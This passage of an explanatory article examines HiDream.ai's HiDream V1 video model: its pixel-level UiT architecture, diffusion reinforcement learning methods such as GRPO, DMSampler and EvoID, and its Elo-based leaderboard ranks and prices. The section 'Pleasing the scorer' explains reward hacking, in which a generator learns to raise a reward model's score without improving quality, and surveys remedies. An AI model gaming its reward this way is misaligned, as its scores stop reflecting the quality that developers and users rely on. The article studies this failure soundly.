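An ablation, in which researchers train the model again with one part removed or replaced and compare the results, would help to separate these causes. HiDream.ai published none for UiT, so its benchmark tables measure the quality of the finished model but not how much the architecture contributed to it.

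Baidu's *HiUni* has relevant ablations, although none adds a VAE. The model sends the noisy image through a vision encoder built for understanding pictures, and passes the raw pixels to the output layers by a second route. Access to raw pixels improved its average score on OneIG, an image-generation benchmark. It scored 0.314 with them, 0.284 when the second route carried features from the vision encoder instead, and 0.267 without the second route.

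Another of Baidu's comparisons is evidence against sharing one network between tasks. A copy trained only on image generation scored 0.390, while a copy also trained on text and image understanding scored 0.314. Part of that gap may exist because both copies trained for the same number of steps, so the first had more training on image generation. Sharing the network did not reduce performance on understanding.

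Pixel-based generation also has drawbacks that a VAE avoids. Zhang and colleagues saw frequent spikes in the loss when they used a standard diffusion transformer on pixels, and had to simplify its design. The squares that the Reddit user noticed are probably another drawback. UiT's last layer turns each token into its own square of pixels, so neighbouring squares may not match exactly at their edges. A VAE's decoder normally works across those borders and smooths them.

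The Reddit user blamed the settings, but the makers of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, built a tool for this problem. It runs the model several times with the patch grid shifted and averages the results. ComfyUI's guide lists the tool as experimental but has it on by default for the full model.

雷峰网 pointed out that the new architecture is not compatible with the many add-ons that users of older image models have accumulated for new styles and for controlling poses.

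### From one picture to ten seconds of video

With the image model's patches, the count for the 300 frames of a 10-second 1080p clip is:

1,920 ÷ 32 = 60 patches across

1,080 ÷ 32 = 33.75, so 34 patches down

60 × 34 × 300 = 612,000 tokens

That is 149 times as many tokens as the 2,048 × 2,048 picture, so attention would have to make about 22,000 times as many comparisons in every layer at every denoising step. A 20-second clip, the longest HiDream V1 offers, would quadruple the number of comparisons.

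UiT also loses the advantage it had with still images, because a video VAE compresses time as well as space. Grouping HunyuanVideo's 76 × 135 × 240 positions two by two within each frame gives 76 × 68 × 120 = 620,160 tokens, almost the same number as UiT needs. But a latent token holds 64 numbers and a pixel token holds 3,072, so the pixel model has to keep about 48 times as many values consistent from frame to frame.

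HiDream.ai's engineers could have reduced the load in several ways. If each patch covered four frames, the clip would need 153,000 tokens, but each token would hold 12,288 colour values. Generating at half the width and height would also give 153,000 tokens, and would require a second model to enlarge the result. They could also have put a VAE back and kept the rest of UiT, in which case text, video and sound would still share one transformer, but the design would no longer be "pixel-level".

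Two further problems are specific to video. First, a faint grid that is tolerable in a photograph would be more visible in a clip, because the grid would stay still while objects moved behind it. ComfyUI's remedy runs the model several extra times, which would take a lot of compute at this length. Second, LPIPS and DINO, as HiDream.ai used them, compare single images, so a video model needs some other training signal to learn, for example, that a ball should not slow down in mid-air.

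Other parts of the design transfer to video more easily. Reference images can enter the sequence as they do now, and so could a starting frame for image-to-video. The attention rule would also work for video and sound, with noisy tokens of both kinds attending to the prompt and to each other. The prompt agent looks like a forerunner of HiDream V1's planning step, which makes it more likely that a separate language model writes the shot plan.

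### What is public about HiDream V1's design

HiDream.ai has stated publicly that HiDream V1 uses UiT and joint generation. Its launch release does not cover video compression, audio tokens or size.

The closest thing to a clue about compression in HiDream V1 is 智东西's June article about the commercial image model, published three months before the video model came out. It describes an architecture that maps pixels, text tokens and "video voxels" into one shared space. A voxel is a small block of a volume, so the phrase suggests patches that cover several frames, but these could be blocks of raw pixels or of a VAE's code. Any conclusion that HiDream V1 has no VAE is an inference from the image model.

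The image report is even less informative about sound, because HiDream-O1-Image does not produce any. The number of audio tokens is unlikely to be the obstacle, since ten seconds of audio takes about 436 tokens at the rate SkyReels-V4 uses, compared with hundreds of thousands for the picture. HiDream.ai could have used an audio VAE, as most joint systems do, or patches of the raw sound wave, which would be closer to UiT's approach.

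HiDream.ai has trained a UiT network with more than 200 billion parameters on still images, for its Pro image model. Running a network that large on 612,000 tokens would take an enormous amount of compute, so a smaller video model seems more likely, but this is a guess based only on compute.

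## How the model was trained towards human preferences

After the main training, HiDream.ai refined HiDream V1 with diffusion reinforcement learning, which trains a diffusion model further to produce outputs that a reward model scores higher. The company writes in its release, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量*, that its reward model matches human understanding and taste and scores picture quality, meaning, motion, physical plausibility and sound. It did not publish the algorithm, the preference data, the weight of each quality, or a comparison of the model before and after this training.

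### Turning preferences into a score

Ordinary diffusion training teaches a network to reproduce real clips. Nothing in the objective measures whether people like the result. To add that, developers usually show people pairs of clips made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict the answers, commonly with this formula:

probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

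If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If most people choose B instead, training raises B's score relative to A's.

*Identity-GRPO* (2025), whose code Alibaba published, built a similar reward model for scenes with several people. Its training data combined human comparisons of paired clips with synthetically distorted clips, and focused on whether each person stayed recognisable. Reinforcement learning with this reward model improved measures of human consistency by up to 18.9%.

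HiDream.ai's reward model has to cover much more, and the qualities it scores can conflict, so the company had to decide how much each one counts. For example, a clip with almost no movement is easy to keep sharp and free of physical errors, but it is a poor response to a prompt about a sprint.

### From scores to better clips

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the generation of an image as a chain of decisions, one for each denoising step. For a clip made in 50 steps:

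p(path | prompt) = p(step 1) × p(step 2) × … × p(step 50)

Each factor is the probability of that step, given the prompt and the noisy clip so far.

These probabilities are only meaningful if the steps are partly random. In ordinary flow matching, the same starting noise always leads to the same clip, so developers add a little fresh noise at each step during reinforcement learning. For example, the network might move one of the clip's numbers to 0.30, and the added noise might take it to 0.35. Training then shifts the network's prediction towards 0.35 if the finished clip scores well, which makes that step more likely next time, or away from 0.35 if the clip scores badly.

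Developers usually switch off the added noise in the finished product, so users get clips from a slightly different process than the one the developers optimised. Sheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) analyse the resulting "reward gap" in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity In Training Diffusion Models For RLHF*.

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates several clips for one prompt and compares them with one another. In simplified form, training maximises:

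objective = average of (advantage × log p(path)) − β × drift

advantage = (clip's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Drift is a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how heavily it counts. Here is an invented example for the prompt "A glass rolls off a table and breaks":

| Clip | What happens | Score | Advantage | Effect on its denoising steps |
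|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The glass falls and shatters, with the crash on time | 0.8 | +1.18 | Much more likely |
| B | The glass shatters, but the crash comes late | 0.6 | +0.39 | Slightly more likely |
| C | The glass lands and stays whole | 0.5 | 0 | No push either way |
| D | The glass sinks into the floor | 0.1 | −1.57 | Much less likely |

The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so clip A's advantage is 0.3 ÷ 0.255, or 1.18. Each clip is compared only with others from the same prompt, so a difficult prompt does not count against the model. A clip that scores only 0.2 still gets a positive advantage if the others score 0.1.

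HiDream.ai may have used a different method. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several alternatives, including ReFL, which updates the generator directly using the reward model's gradients, and Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs that people have already compared. The term "Diffusion Reinforcement Learning" in the company's release could refer to any of them.

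### How far to move from the original model

The drift term matters because the reward model knows far less about video than the generator does. With no limit, training could give up much of what the generator learned from real clips in exchange for a slightly higher score. In theory, the best balance between score and drift is:

new probability of a clip ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose the original model could produce only the four clips in the table, each 25% of the time. With β = 0.5, the new model produces A 41% of the time, B 27%, C 22% and D 10%, and the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.61. With β = 0.1, the average reaches 0.76 and D appears less than 0.1% of the time, which nearly eliminates the sinking glass. However, A now appears 84% of the time, so users get the same clip most of the time.

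Developers normally have to choose β before training. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to adjust the balance afterwards by mixing the predictions of the original and retrained models, as classifier-free guidance mixes its two predictions. The paper finds that changing the strength of this mix is mathematically equivalent to changing β.

### The papers behind HiDream.ai's method

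智东西 connects three 2026 papers with HiDream V1: DMSampler, from the machine-learning conference ICML, and DiffusionCompass and EvoID, from the computer-vision conferences ECCV and CVPR.

Searches of the web and preprint servers turned up no paper called DiffusionCompass. It may have appeared under another title, as DMSampler did. 智东西 says only that the paper is about controlling generation quality, which could mean many things in this field.

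DMSampler, the method in *Distillation Models are Good Samplers for Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), addresses the computation needed to generate training samples. At 50 denoising steps each, the four clips with the glass take 200 runs of the network before the model can learn from their scores. According to the paper, generating samples like these takes up most of the training time.

The researchers use a faster, distilled student model for most of this work. The main model still runs the early denoising steps, which they consider the most important, and the student finishes the clip. Each clip then takes 4 to 8 steps, so four clips take 16 to 32 model runs.

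As the main model improves, a student that isn't updated would produce clips that the main model no longer makes. DMSampler therefore alternates between training the main model on the scores and distilling the student again from the improved model. The distillation reuses high-scoring samples so that the student keeps what reinforcement learning has just added.

In text-to-image and text-to-video experiments, DMSampler produced more legible text and better scores on GenEval and VBench, a set of automatic video tests, while using substantially fewer GPU hours. The abstract doesn't quantify these gains. The method works with several reinforcement learning algorithms, so the one HiDream.ai chose for HiDream V1 can't be inferred from it. The paper links to code under HiDream.ai's name, which confirms the connection to the company. A video developer would have good reason to use the method, since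 generating each sample of a 10-second clip takes a lot of compute.

### EvoID and the copied face

*EvoID* (2026) is about generating videos of a particular person from a reference photograph. A model trained mainly to match the photograph often produces an accurate face on a person who barely moves, which researchers call the "copy-paste" effect. A reward for facial similarity can make this worse. *Identity-GRPO* found that scores from ArcFace, a face-recognition network, also depend heavily on things other than identity, so a model can raise them by copying the photograph.

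According to a summary on the site Papernotes, *EvoID* starts with two copies of VACE-14B, an open video model from Alibaba: a stable one and an exploring one. The stable copy generates eight clips per prompt, several scorers rate them, and the exploring copy learns from the ratings. The stable copy is then gradually updated towards the exploring one.

EvoID does not need the probability of each denoising step. It adds noise to the finished clips again and compares the directions that the two copies predict. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use the same construction, with a loss that depends on the clip's reward r, between 0 and 1:

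loss = r × (v⁺ − v)² + (1 − r) × (v⁻ − v)²

Here v is the direction that leads back to the clip. In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the exploring copy's prediction, and v⁻ is the same distance from the stable copy's prediction, on the opposite side. Suppose v is 1.2 and the stable copy predicts 1.0. If the clip has r = 1, the loss is lowest when the exploring copy predicts 1.2, which makes the clip more likely. If r = 0, the loss is lowest at 0.8, and if r = 0.5, the prediction stays at 1.0.

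EvoID limits drift with two further terms:

total loss = policy loss + 0.01 × distance from teacher + 0.2 × distance from starting model

The policy loss is the part that depends on rewards. The teacher is Wan2.1-T2V-14B, a frozen text-to-video model that does not take a reference photograph as input.

The reward combines seven automatic measures with an assessment by a multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-30B. Two of the measures compare faces and one checks the clip against the text. The other four rate aesthetics, quality over time, naturalness and the amount of movement. For each batch of clips, the language model also gives more weight to whatever is weakest. If the faces match but the people don't move, for example, quality of motion counts for more.

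Training used 291 faces and ran for 200 updates of 32 clips each, or 6,400 clips in total. It took about 36 hours on 36 Nvidia H100 processors. The researchers then tested the model on 60 pairs of faces and prompts from OpenS2V-Eval, a benchmark for this task. They also added their own measure, EvoScore, in which a multimodal language model judges the whole clip.

| Model | EvoScore | Total score | Face similarity |
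|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B, the starting model | 0.544 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| ViduQ2, a commercial model | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.514 |
| Hailuo, a commercial model | 0.588 | 0.653 | 0.577 |
| EvoID | 0.682 | 0.704 | 0.745 |
| EvoID, with EvoScore as an extra reward | 0.718 | 0.687 | 0.675 |

Reinforcement learning raised the total score from 0.658 to 0.685 with all the rewards weighted equally and no teacher. Adding the teacher raised it to 0.706, so the limit on drift improved the results as well as keeping training stable. The highest total, 0.715, came from a version that used only the automatic measures, with preset weights. Adding the language model's opinion as a reward lowered the total to 0.685 but raised EvoScore from 0.664 to 0.675, so which version is best depends on the score used to compare them.

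These experiments are good evidence that the method works on clips of people, but weaker evidence about HiDream V1, because the researchers trained Alibaba's model and none of the rewards scored sound. 智东西 writes that the three papers gave technical support to HiDream V1's development, which could mean that HiDream.ai used the methods directly or only that its engineers learned from them.

### Pleasing the scorer

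The bottom row of EvoID's results also shows the main difficulty with this kind of training. When the researchers made EvoScore a reward, it rose from 0.682 to 0.718, but face similarity and the total score both fell. The Papernotes summary describes this as progress, since a face that turns and changes expression resembles a photograph less closely than a copied face does. But the model may also have learned to produce whatever the language model happens to score highly, and the automatic scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. The CVPR abstract gives this version's figures, 0.687 and 0.718, as its main results.

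Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A reward model learns from limited examples, so it makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours any clip that scores highly, even if the score is wrong.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows the problem in image generators without reinforcement learning. It finds that common models of human preference are strongly biased towards high classifier-free guidance. Turning the guidance up improves the scores because the image fits the prompt more strongly, even if the image itself gets worse. If changing one setting can raise scores while making images worse, many rounds of training against the same scorer probably can too.

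Training on a reward also commonly reduces variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that image models trained too hard on a reward produce much less diverse images. It corrects the reward model by learning a direction in that model's internal representation that offsets its bias. It also introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark that measures variety directly. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Adaptive Diffusion Policy Optimization with Dynamic Step Alignment*, found the same loss and used entropy, a measure of randomness, to keep the model exploring.

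NVIDIA's researchers trace reward hacking to the drift limit. The usual limit compares the new model with the original on clips that the new model generates. Once those clips no longer resemble the original training data, the comparison is a poor measure of what is wrong with them. NVIDIA's method, DDRL, trains the model on the reward while continuing ordinary diffusion training on real or synthetic data, so the model keeps learning from good examples. In tests on high-resolution images and video that used over a million GPU hours, DDRL beat the comparison methods on both reward scores and human preference. The thousands of human evaluations make DDRL the most convincing of the remedies, because better reward scores alone would not show that hacking had decreased.

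*Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (Kim, 2026) adds a reward based on the image model's own confidence. In models already trained on an outside reward, it improved composition and lettering but slightly lowered the outside reward's score. Because a model can be confident and wrong, the confidence reward is better used alongside an outside reward than in place of one.

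HiDream.ai has not disclosed which of these precautions, if any, it took with HiDream V1.

### Plausible physics and correct physics

Training on physical plausibility should remove some mistakes. Most people notice when a glass in a clip sinks into the floor, so a reward model trained on their choices will probably give that clip a low score. Errors that people overlook, or even like, are harder to remove this way.

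A glass that falls from a table 75 centimetres high takes √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.81) = 0.39 seconds to reach the floor, or about 12 frames at 30 frames a second. If it takes 18 frames in a generated clip, gravity there is 4.2 metres per second squared, less than half its real value. Many viewers would not notice, and some might prefer the slower fall because they can see the glass turn. If enough viewers preferred it, reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to generate the wrong fall.

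The same can happen with sound. The bang of a firework 343 metres away arrives a second after the flash, but films usually play the two together, so viewers may think the accurate version is badly synchronised. A reward for sound that matches the picture could then train the model to leave out the delay.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), from Microsoft Research, argues that developers still optimise video diffusion models mainly for plausible results, a particular weakness when a clip must meet explicit spatial, temporal or logical constraints. The alternative is a reward that a program can check. In *World-R1*, Wang, He and colleagues take a similar approach to geometry, using reinforcement learning to train a text-to-video model towards 3D consistency.

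A program could track the falling glass's height in every frame and compare its acceleration with 9.81 m/s². It would need to know the size of the scene and whether the shot was meant to be in slow motion. Splashing water or a coat in the wind would be much harder to check. Geometric rewards don't detect errors in motion like these, because a room can keep its shape while a ball inside it falls too slowly.

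HiDream.ai says its reward model matches human understanding and taste, which suggests that it scores how videos look, though it could also include checks based on measurement. The company has not published a test of whether the training improved HiDream V1's physics, such as measuring falls and collisions in clips made before and after the training.

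## Blind preference votes on two public leaderboards

At launch, HiDream.ai publicised HiDream V1's ranks on two leaderboards, but it has published no measurements of the model's physics. 凤凰网 reported that day that the model ranked fourth on the image-to-video board of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and eighth on Arena's, a website where the public compares them. Both rankings are based on blind votes in which people choose the clip they prefer from a pair.

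### Who votes, and on which clips

According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis counts only the votes of private evaluators it has screened. An evaluator sees the starting image, the prompt and two clips, placed left and right at random. Each clip has to play for at least eight seconds before the evaluator can choose. On the boards with audio, Artificial Analysis also asks evaluators to judge the sound. It adjusts all the clips to about the same loudness so that no model wins by being louder.

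The company generates the clips from 1,000 pairs of images and prompts. Every model gets the same pairs and, where it supports them, the same settings of 10 seconds, 1080p and 24 frames a second. The prompts cover ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as lip movement and legible text. Physics is one of the ten abilities, which are sampled evenly, so about one pairing in ten is mainly about physics. Evaluators see short hints about what to look for.

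Two of these settings matter for HiDream V1. Clip length is fixed at 10 seconds, so the votes cannot reflect the model's ability to choose a suitable length, which is one of its main selling points. Artificial Analysis also turns on prompt enhancement, the automatic rewriting of prompts, when a developer recommends it. If HiDream.ai recommended it, voters were judging the planner and the video generator together. Customers would use the model that way, but a high rating would then be weaker evidence for the UiT architecture.

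These are the rules for version 2.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis introduced after HiDream V1's launch, and the voters may have been different before then. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed the ratings on its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* to user votes in its Video Arena. By 26 October, it attributed the ratings with audio on its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* page to private evaluators only. Over the same period, the number of votes for one model, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), fell from 14,773 to 5,211, so the company must have discarded many older votes. HiDream V1 came fourth between those two dates, so its voters could have been members of the public, screened evaluators or a mixture.

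Arena's users normally submit their own requests, so the mix of scenes reflects their interests rather than a planned set. As of 1 December 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 2,699,223 votes on 51 image-to-video models.

Arena also ranks clips with sound and silent clips on one board, while Artificial Analysis ranks them separately. Google's Veo 3 is 23rd on Arena with audio and 33rd without it, and its faster version is 24th and 34th. Voters evidently like sound, which gives HiDream V1 an advantage over silent models, but most of its close rivals generate sound too.

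The top models can rank in a different order when their videos have sound. In August, according to Artificial Analysis, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was 9 points ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash on the board with audio but 28 points behind it on the silent board. HiDream.ai reported HiDream V1's rank only on the board with audio. A rank on the silent board would have helped show whether voters liked the model's picture, its sound or both.

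### From votes to ratings

Both leaderboards turn votes into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model's clip will beat the other's:

A's expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

On Arena's table of 1 December, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash leads with 1,510 and HiDream V1 has 1,457. The leader's expected share against HiDream V1 is:

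(1,457 − 1,510) ÷ 400 = −0.1325

10^−0.1325 = 0.737

1 ÷ (1 + 0.737) = 0.576

Viewers should therefore prefer HiDream V1's clip in about 42% of its pairings with the leader, even though the model ranks nine places lower.

Reward models predict preferences with the same curve, but on a different scale. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, rather than updating ratings as results come in, as chess organisations traditionally do. If there are only two video models and A wins 60 votes out of 100, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(60 ÷ 40), or about 70 points. With dozens of models, the fit can also compare two that were never paired in a vote. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A probably has a large lead over C. Arena's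 *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions a Bradley–Terry fit for several of its other boards, and the video board probably uses one too.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because each leaderboard's operator chooses the scale's reference point. Artificial Analysis fixed Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000 in August, then fixed Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) at 1,000 instead in October. The rating of Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.1 fell from 1,106 to 1,061 between the two tables, even though its lead over that Kling model grew from 34 points to 61.

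Percentages of a rating are misleading for the same reason. Arena lists MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, at 99% of the leader's score. P-Video, a much weaker model, is at 82% by the same measure, although the leader should beat it in 83% of their pairings.

### Why a rank can overstate a difference

Ratings are estimates, and they are rough when there are few votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95% interval for the rating gap runs from roughly 0 to 140 points, so A may be barely better than B or far better. With 4,000 votes and the same win share, the interval narrows to about 59 to 81 points.

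More votes do not remove every source of error. Artificial Analysis treats each vote as independent when it calculates its intervals, and warns that the intervals may be slightly too narrow if votes on the same prompt, or from the same person, tend to agree. For example, if a model happens to produce an unusually good clip of a dog catching a ball, ten people might vote for it, but they would have tested the model on only one scene.

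On the board of 26 October, models far apart in rank could be close in score. MiniMax H3, in a 768p version, was first with 1,140 (interval 1,124 to 1,156), and Seedance 2.0 was seventh with 1,121 (interval 1,103 to 1,139). The intervals overlap by 15 points, a little under half the length of each, and the first model should beat the seventh in only 53% of pairings. FLUX 3 was eighth with 1,086, which put it 35 points behind seventh place, although only 19 points separated first from seventh.

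The first- and seventh-place models are 19 points apart, with margins of error of 16 and 18 points. The combined margin is √(16² + 18²), or about 24 points, so the votes do not clearly separate the two. Combining the margins is a better check than looking for overlap, which does not prove that two models are equally good. Artificial Analysis also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model, which was 1 to 6 for the first-place model, 2 to 7 for the seventh, and only 8 for FLUX 3.

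By the same rough calculation, HiDream V1, which is tenth on Arena, could plausibly belong anywhere from 9th to 13th. On 6 March 2026, Arena (2026) gave margins of about 6 to 13 points for leading image-to-video models. If HiDream V1 and its neighbours had margins of 10 in December, a gap would need to exceed about 14 points to be clear. The ninth model, gemini-omni-flash, was 9 points ahead of HiDream V1. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was 4 points behind, FLUX 3 Video was 6 behind and HappyHorse 1.0, in 13th place, was 14 behind. HiDream V1's 53-point gap to the leader is well beyond the margin of error.

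### Fourth on Artificial Analysis

Neither HiDream.ai nor the press reports of the launch gave a rating, interval or number of votes for the fourth place. The board of 24 August, three weeks earlier, gives some idea of what the rank could mean. Seedance 2.0 (1,191), MiniMax H3 (1,184) and Gemini Omni Flash (1,182) were almost level at the top, and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was fourth, well behind at 1,111.

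If those four ratings had barely moved by mid-September, any rating between 1,111 and 1,182 would have put HiDream V1 in fourth place. Near the top of that range, it would have been practically as good as the leaders. Near the bottom, voters would have preferred Gemini Omni Flash to it in about 60% of pairings. 庆福 wrote that HiDream V1 followed right behind leading models such as MiniMax H3 and Seedance, which would be true at either end of the range.

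The board also lacked an important rival, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, when HiDream V1 launched. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, but on 26 October Artificial Analysis still listed it as added in the past 30 days, so it must have joined the board at least 11 days after HiDream V1's launch. By late October it was third with a score of 1,138, the same as the second-placed model.

Alibaba's Wan 3.0 may have been on the board when HiDream V1 came fourth. It was missing on 24 August and present on 26 October, but was not among the additions of the previous 30 days, so it joined between late August and late September. The same is true of Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and MiniMax H3 Max. 智东西 opened its hands-on report with the releases of Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0, then described HiDream V1 as breaking into the top four. A reader could easily assume that all of them had been ranked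 together.

HiDream V1 does not seem to be on the 26 October board, where none of the 23 entries has a September release date. Artificial Analysis had cut the list from 31 models and had also dropped established ones such as SkyReels V4 and Wan 2.7, so the absence is not a sign that voters had turned against HiDream V1. The reason may be that HiDream.ai had announced no API at launch, since Artificial Analysis covers services that are, or will be, open to the public through an API.

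The later versions of the benchmark could provide more evidence about HiDream.ai's main claim. In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis extended its ten ability categories to the image-to-video leaderboards, and it publishes a separate ranking for each category that gets enough votes. A high physics ranking would be more relevant to a "physics-oriented" model than fourth place overall. But it would still measure which clips people preferred, and viewers can prefer a clip with inaccurate physics, such as one where an object falls too slowly.

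### Two boards, one kind of evidence

HiDream.ai's release, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中国力量*, presents the two ranks as complementary, describing Artificial Analysis as a standardised, reproducible test and Arena as a measure of real users' preferences. 庆福 draws a similar contrast and says the two results cross-validate each other.

Artificial Analysis standardises the prompts and settings, but people's votes determine the rating, as they do on Arena, so the contrast is wrong. Earlier publicity for the company had described the method correctly. In June, 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) explained that Artificial Analysis ranked image models through anonymous comparisons, user votes and Elo ratings.

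Good results on two leaderboards are stronger evidence than a good result on one, because different people probably watched different clips, which makes luck with a few prompts a less likely explanation. However, the agreement doesn't rule out a fault that most viewers overlook. HiDream.ai also says it trained the model with a reward model that matches human taste, so preference votes test the model on the quality it was trained for.

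The two leaderboards also sometimes rank the same models in a different order. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was 27 points ahead of SkyReels V4 on Artificial Analysis in August, but 24 points behind it on Arena in December. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance alone. Differences in prompts, voters and resolution could all have contributed. Arena tests that Grok model at 720p.

### Eighth, then tenth, on Arena

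Arena added an entry called hidream-o1-video to its image-to-video board on 14 September, the day before the launch. It had already added MiniMax H3 (3 August), Seedance 2.5 (17 August), Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (27 August) and Wan 3.0 (2 September). HiDream V1 ranked eighth on a board that included all four, so its Arena rank is a better guide to its position among current models than its fourth place on Artificial Analysis.

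The two ranks may differ mostly because the leaderboards included different models. Seven of the models ranked above HiDream V1 in December were older than it. Three of them, Seedance 2.0, MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash, were also the top three on Artificial Analysis in August. Another three, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, were not on that board in August. The seventh, SkyReels V4, did less well on Artificial Analysis.

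On 30 September, Arena added a second entry, hidream-o1-video-1.0, which ranked tenth on 1 December. Arena does not explain in its changelog how the two entries differ. They could be the same model under two names, or HiDream.ai could have supplied an updated version. The first entry is not in December's top 15, so Arena has either retired it or ranked it lower.

If both entries are the same model, HiDream V1 fell from eighth to tenth because two higher-ranked models, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Kling 4.0, joined Arena after 26 October. Without them it would still be eighth, so the drop is no sign that voters came to like it less.

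### How HiDream.ai reported its image models' ranks

HiDream.ai's release also cites ranks for its image models, all from the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard. It says the commercial HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 once ranked second in the world, and a 快科技 report from 11 June supports this. The report placed the model behind OpenAI, with a rating of 1,265 from more than 4,000 comparisons. 智东西 reported its rank as third in September, but another model may have overtaken it after June.

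HiDream.ai also says in the release that the open version once ranked second on this board, but this claim is harder to accept. On its own model page, the company writes that HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 debuted in eighth place and was set to become the leading model with open weights. 快科技 likewise reported that it came first among open models. The release gives no date or rating for a later rise to second place, so eighth overall is better supported.

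庆福 adds that HiDream-I1, an older open model, reached the top of Artificial Analysis within 24 hours of its release. A rank that early is normally based on far fewer votes than the 4,000 behind version 1.5. Arena has ranked HiDream-O1-Image on its text-to-image board since 21 May, but HiDream.ai did not mention that ranking in the September release.

### Newer rivals and their prices

Several other video models came out in the months around HiDream V1's release. ByteDance and MiniMax released Seedance 2.5 and H3 on the same day, and Wan 3.0 followed in August. Arena lists a version of Kling 4.0 dated 3 November. On 25 November the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which had debuted in first place for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, ahead of Seedance 2.5, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). A preview of MAGI-2 had ranked sixth in August.

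The table's third column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the Arena ratings. Artificial Analysis uses a different scale, so its ratings are not comparable with Arena's.

| Model | Released (2026) | Should beat HiDream V1 in | Arena rating, 1 Dec | Arena cost per video | Artificial Analysis rating, 26 Oct | Artificial Analysis cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream V1 | 15 Sept | – | 1,457 | $0.97 | – | – |
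| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Joined Arena after 26 Oct | 58% | 1,510 | $0.70 | – | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Aug | 54% | 1,488 | $1.00 | 1,132 ± 17 | $9.12 |
| Kling 4.0 | Nov | 56% | 1,498 | $1.54 | – | – |
| MiniMax H3 | 31 July | 55% | 1,495 | $1.30 | 1,140 ± 16 (768p) | $4.80 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 31 July | 55% | 1,495 (720p) | $2.31 | 1,138 ± 17 | $34.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Aug | 54% | 1,483 | $2.00 | 1,127 ± 16 | $12.00 |
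| MAGI-2 | 25 Nov | – | Not in top 15 | – | – | About $4 (list price) |

HiDream V1 is cheaper on Arena than eight of the nine models ranked above it. Seedance 2.5 costs more than twice as much per video and should win 55% of its pairings with HiDream V1. For someone who needs hundreds of clips, that advantage may not be worth the extra money.

The exception is Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which has the highest rating and costs only $0.70. Arena marks a model as offering the best score for its cost if no other model is both cheaper and better rated. HiDream V1 does not qualify, but only because of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

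Arena's cost column gives the median cost of a video, while Artificial Analysis's gives the price of a minute at 1080p or the nearest resolution it tests. Wan 3.0's figures, $2.00 a video and $12.00 a minute, match if a typical Arena clip lasts ten seconds. At that length, HiDream V1 would cost $5.82 a minute. But HiDream V1 can set clip length automatically, and if its median clip lasts seven seconds, it would cost $8.31 a minute. HiDream.ai announced no price at launch that would show the actual price per minute.

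Resolution also makes a large difference to the price. Ten seconds of Seedance 2.5 costs $5.69 at 1080p, about two and a half times the price Arena lists for a 720p video. Arena's voters see the 720p version, so they may be underrating the 1080p version.

MAGI-2 could undercut HiDream V1. MAGI-2's list price is RMB 0.5 a second at 1080p, or about 70 US cents for ten seconds, and Sand.ai plans to release the weights. 爱范儿 points out that the real cost also depends on failed attempts. If a model charges $0.97 a clip and only half its clips are usable, each usable clip costs $1.94 on average. Neither leaderboard measures the share of usable clips, because voters choose the better of two clips even when both are unusable.

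## Side-by-side tests by technology reporters

Two Chinese technology sites tested HiDream V1 in the week of its launch. 雷峰网 compared it with two rivals on three scenes, and 智东西 tested it alone on six. Reporters usually give reasons for their preferences, which viewer votes don't record. All nine HiDream V1 clips started from a reference picture, so the tests cover image-to-video, as the votes did.

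### Three scenes, three products

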